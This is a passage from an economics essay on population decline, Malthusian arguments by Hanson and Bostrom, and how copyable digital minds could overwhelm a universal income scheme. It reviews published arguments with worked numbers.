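Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, thinks a slowly falling population would be good for most people. In *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (2025), he argues that fertility of 1.6 to 1.9 children per woman might be better for human welfare than replacement level. He is not worried about a shortage of workers, because the share of adult life spent working has fallen by at least 60% since 1800 while income per head in advanced economies has risen 15-fold. He expects machines to be able to do most jobs eventually, and finds it absurd to fear mass unemployment and a lack of workers at the same time.

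He also doubts that innovation needs a large population. Only thousands of scientists took nuclear physics from almost nothing in 1890 to the atomic bomb in 1945. Jones could reply that a small group can achieve a lot in a new field, but that sustaining growth takes more and more researchers as ideas get harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, assumes that the number of researchers must grow by 4% a year to raise productivity by 1.25%. This disagreement hardly matters if AI does the research.

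Turner also expects a smaller workforce to earn higher wages, as European workers did after the Black Death, but higher wages wouldn't help people without jobs in a post-labor economy. His argument that a smaller population would make housing cheaper would still apply. He cites research by Bank of Canada economists in which immigration equal to 1% of an American county's population was associated with a 3.8% rise in house prices and a 2.2% rise in rents. Growth in the native-born population had about twice the effect.

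The main weakness in Turner's case is that nothing guarantees the population will decline gradually. He expects global fertility of about 1.75 to reduce the population by roughly 30% over a century. If fertility stayed at that level, the population would fall by about 45% in each later century, once today's large young generations had grown old. He also accepts that South Korea's rate of 0.8 is too low. If it lasted, there would eventually be 1.5 retired people for every worker. That ratio would be meaningless if nobody worked, but the country's population would still fall by more than 60% with each generation.

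Child payments might keep some countries, such as the United States, within Turner's range. South Korea's fertility rate would reach only about 1.1, even if payments of $10,000 a year per child raised births by the full 38% estimated earlier.

### When numbers catch up with abundance

The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both applied Malthus's argument to a much longer period, arguing that even an extremely rich society could become poor again if its population kept growing.

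Hanson's essay *This Is the Dream Time* (2009) argues that income cannot keep growing at familiar rates for a million years. Even if income doubled only once a century, after about 23,000 years each of our galaxy's roughly 10^70 atoms would have to support, on average, more than today's entire world income. If people remain free to have as many children as they like, Hanson expects some groups to keep growing faster than the economy until most people live near subsistence. He regards the present, with its rising incomes and small families, as a brief exception.

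In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers people who no longer work but own the machines. Their wealth could at first grow much faster than their numbers. Over many generations, however, the people most inclined to have large families would make up a growing share of the population, and their descendants could divide the wealth until little was left for each. Bostrom doesn't think this is inevitable, because a society could coordinate to limit population growth.

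Settling other planets would only postpone the problem. If a civilisation expanded in every direction at a constant speed, its territory would increase with the cube of time, so after *t* years it would be growing at a proportional rate of 3/*t* a year. At three children per woman, population grows by about 1.2% a year. After roughly 250 years, population would be growing at a faster rate than territory, regardless of how fast the ships were.

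Both arguments require a group whose fertility stays high for a very long time. If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years, they would number 8 billion in just under 300 years. After about 420 years, long before Hanson's physical limits would apply, there would be 100 times as many Amish as there are people today, enough to cancel a hundredfold rise in output.

The evidence on cash weakens the idea that abundance alone would cause such growth. Even lottery prizes of over $1 million led to few, if any, additional births among American winners, and fertility has been falling in most groups that once had large families. But averages can't rule out an exceptional group that keeps having large families, and Hanson and Bostrom's argument requires only one. No study has tested how such a group would respond to a full income for every child.

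A society would also have generations to react to a fast-growing group. It could reduce the payments for later children, although this would raise the objections about poverty and freedom described earlier. Keeping such a rule for thousands of years would be much harder, because a single country that refused to adopt it could eventually outgrow the rest.

### Digital minds

The time scale would shrink from centuries to months if computer programs could claim a share of the income. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines software copies of human brains, which he calls ems. Anyone with the hardware can copy a skilled em as often as employers want, so wages fall close to the cost of running an em. The economy doubles every month or so, and humans live on whatever capital they own.

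In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider what digital minds might be owed. They argue that population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. A child is born after nine months and takes about two decades to grow up, whereas a copied program would be an adult immediately and could start making its own copies. They conclude that unlimited copying would make demands for transfer payments effectively impossible to satisfy.

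Suppose the earlier scheme, which pays 340 million people $10,000 each a year, also gave equal shares to 1 million digital minds whose number doubles every month. After six months there would be 64 million digital minds, and the yearly payment would fall to about $8,400. After a year there would be 4.1 billion, and the payment would be about $770. With human births alone, at three children per woman, the payment would take almost 60 years to halve.

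This collapse happens only if the number of claims grows faster than the money to pay them. In Hanson's scenario the new minds work, and the economy grows about as fast as their number, so a fixed share of output could keep up, at least until land or energy ran short. The danger is greatest if minds qualify whether or not they produce anything, and if the payment exceeds the cost of running a mind. If running a mind cost $1,000 a year and each one received $10,000, every copy would bring in $9,000 a year for itself or its owner, and a company could make copies just to collect the money.

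We can't infer from evidence on human births how digital minds would respond to such an incentive. The effects in the earlier studies were modest partly because parents need a partner, a pregnancy and years of their own time, and because most of them want only a few children. A digital mind might face none of these limits. The number of copies would depend on the supply of hardware and on whoever decided to make them.

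The outcome would therefore depend heavily on who qualifies for a share. The government could pay only humans, or divide an original's share among its copies so that copying brought no extra income. It could also require anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough money to support it. Korinek and Lockwood's proposal, described earlier, treats independent AI systems as taxpayers whose capital helps pay for human incomes.

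Excluding digital minds from a universal income would be easy to justify if they had no experiences, but much harder if some could suffer, because a mind without an income could depend entirely on its owner to keep it running. Shulman and Bostrom add that some digital minds might get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. If the aim is to maximise total wellbeing, such minds could have a stronger claim to the money than people, even if nobody copied them.
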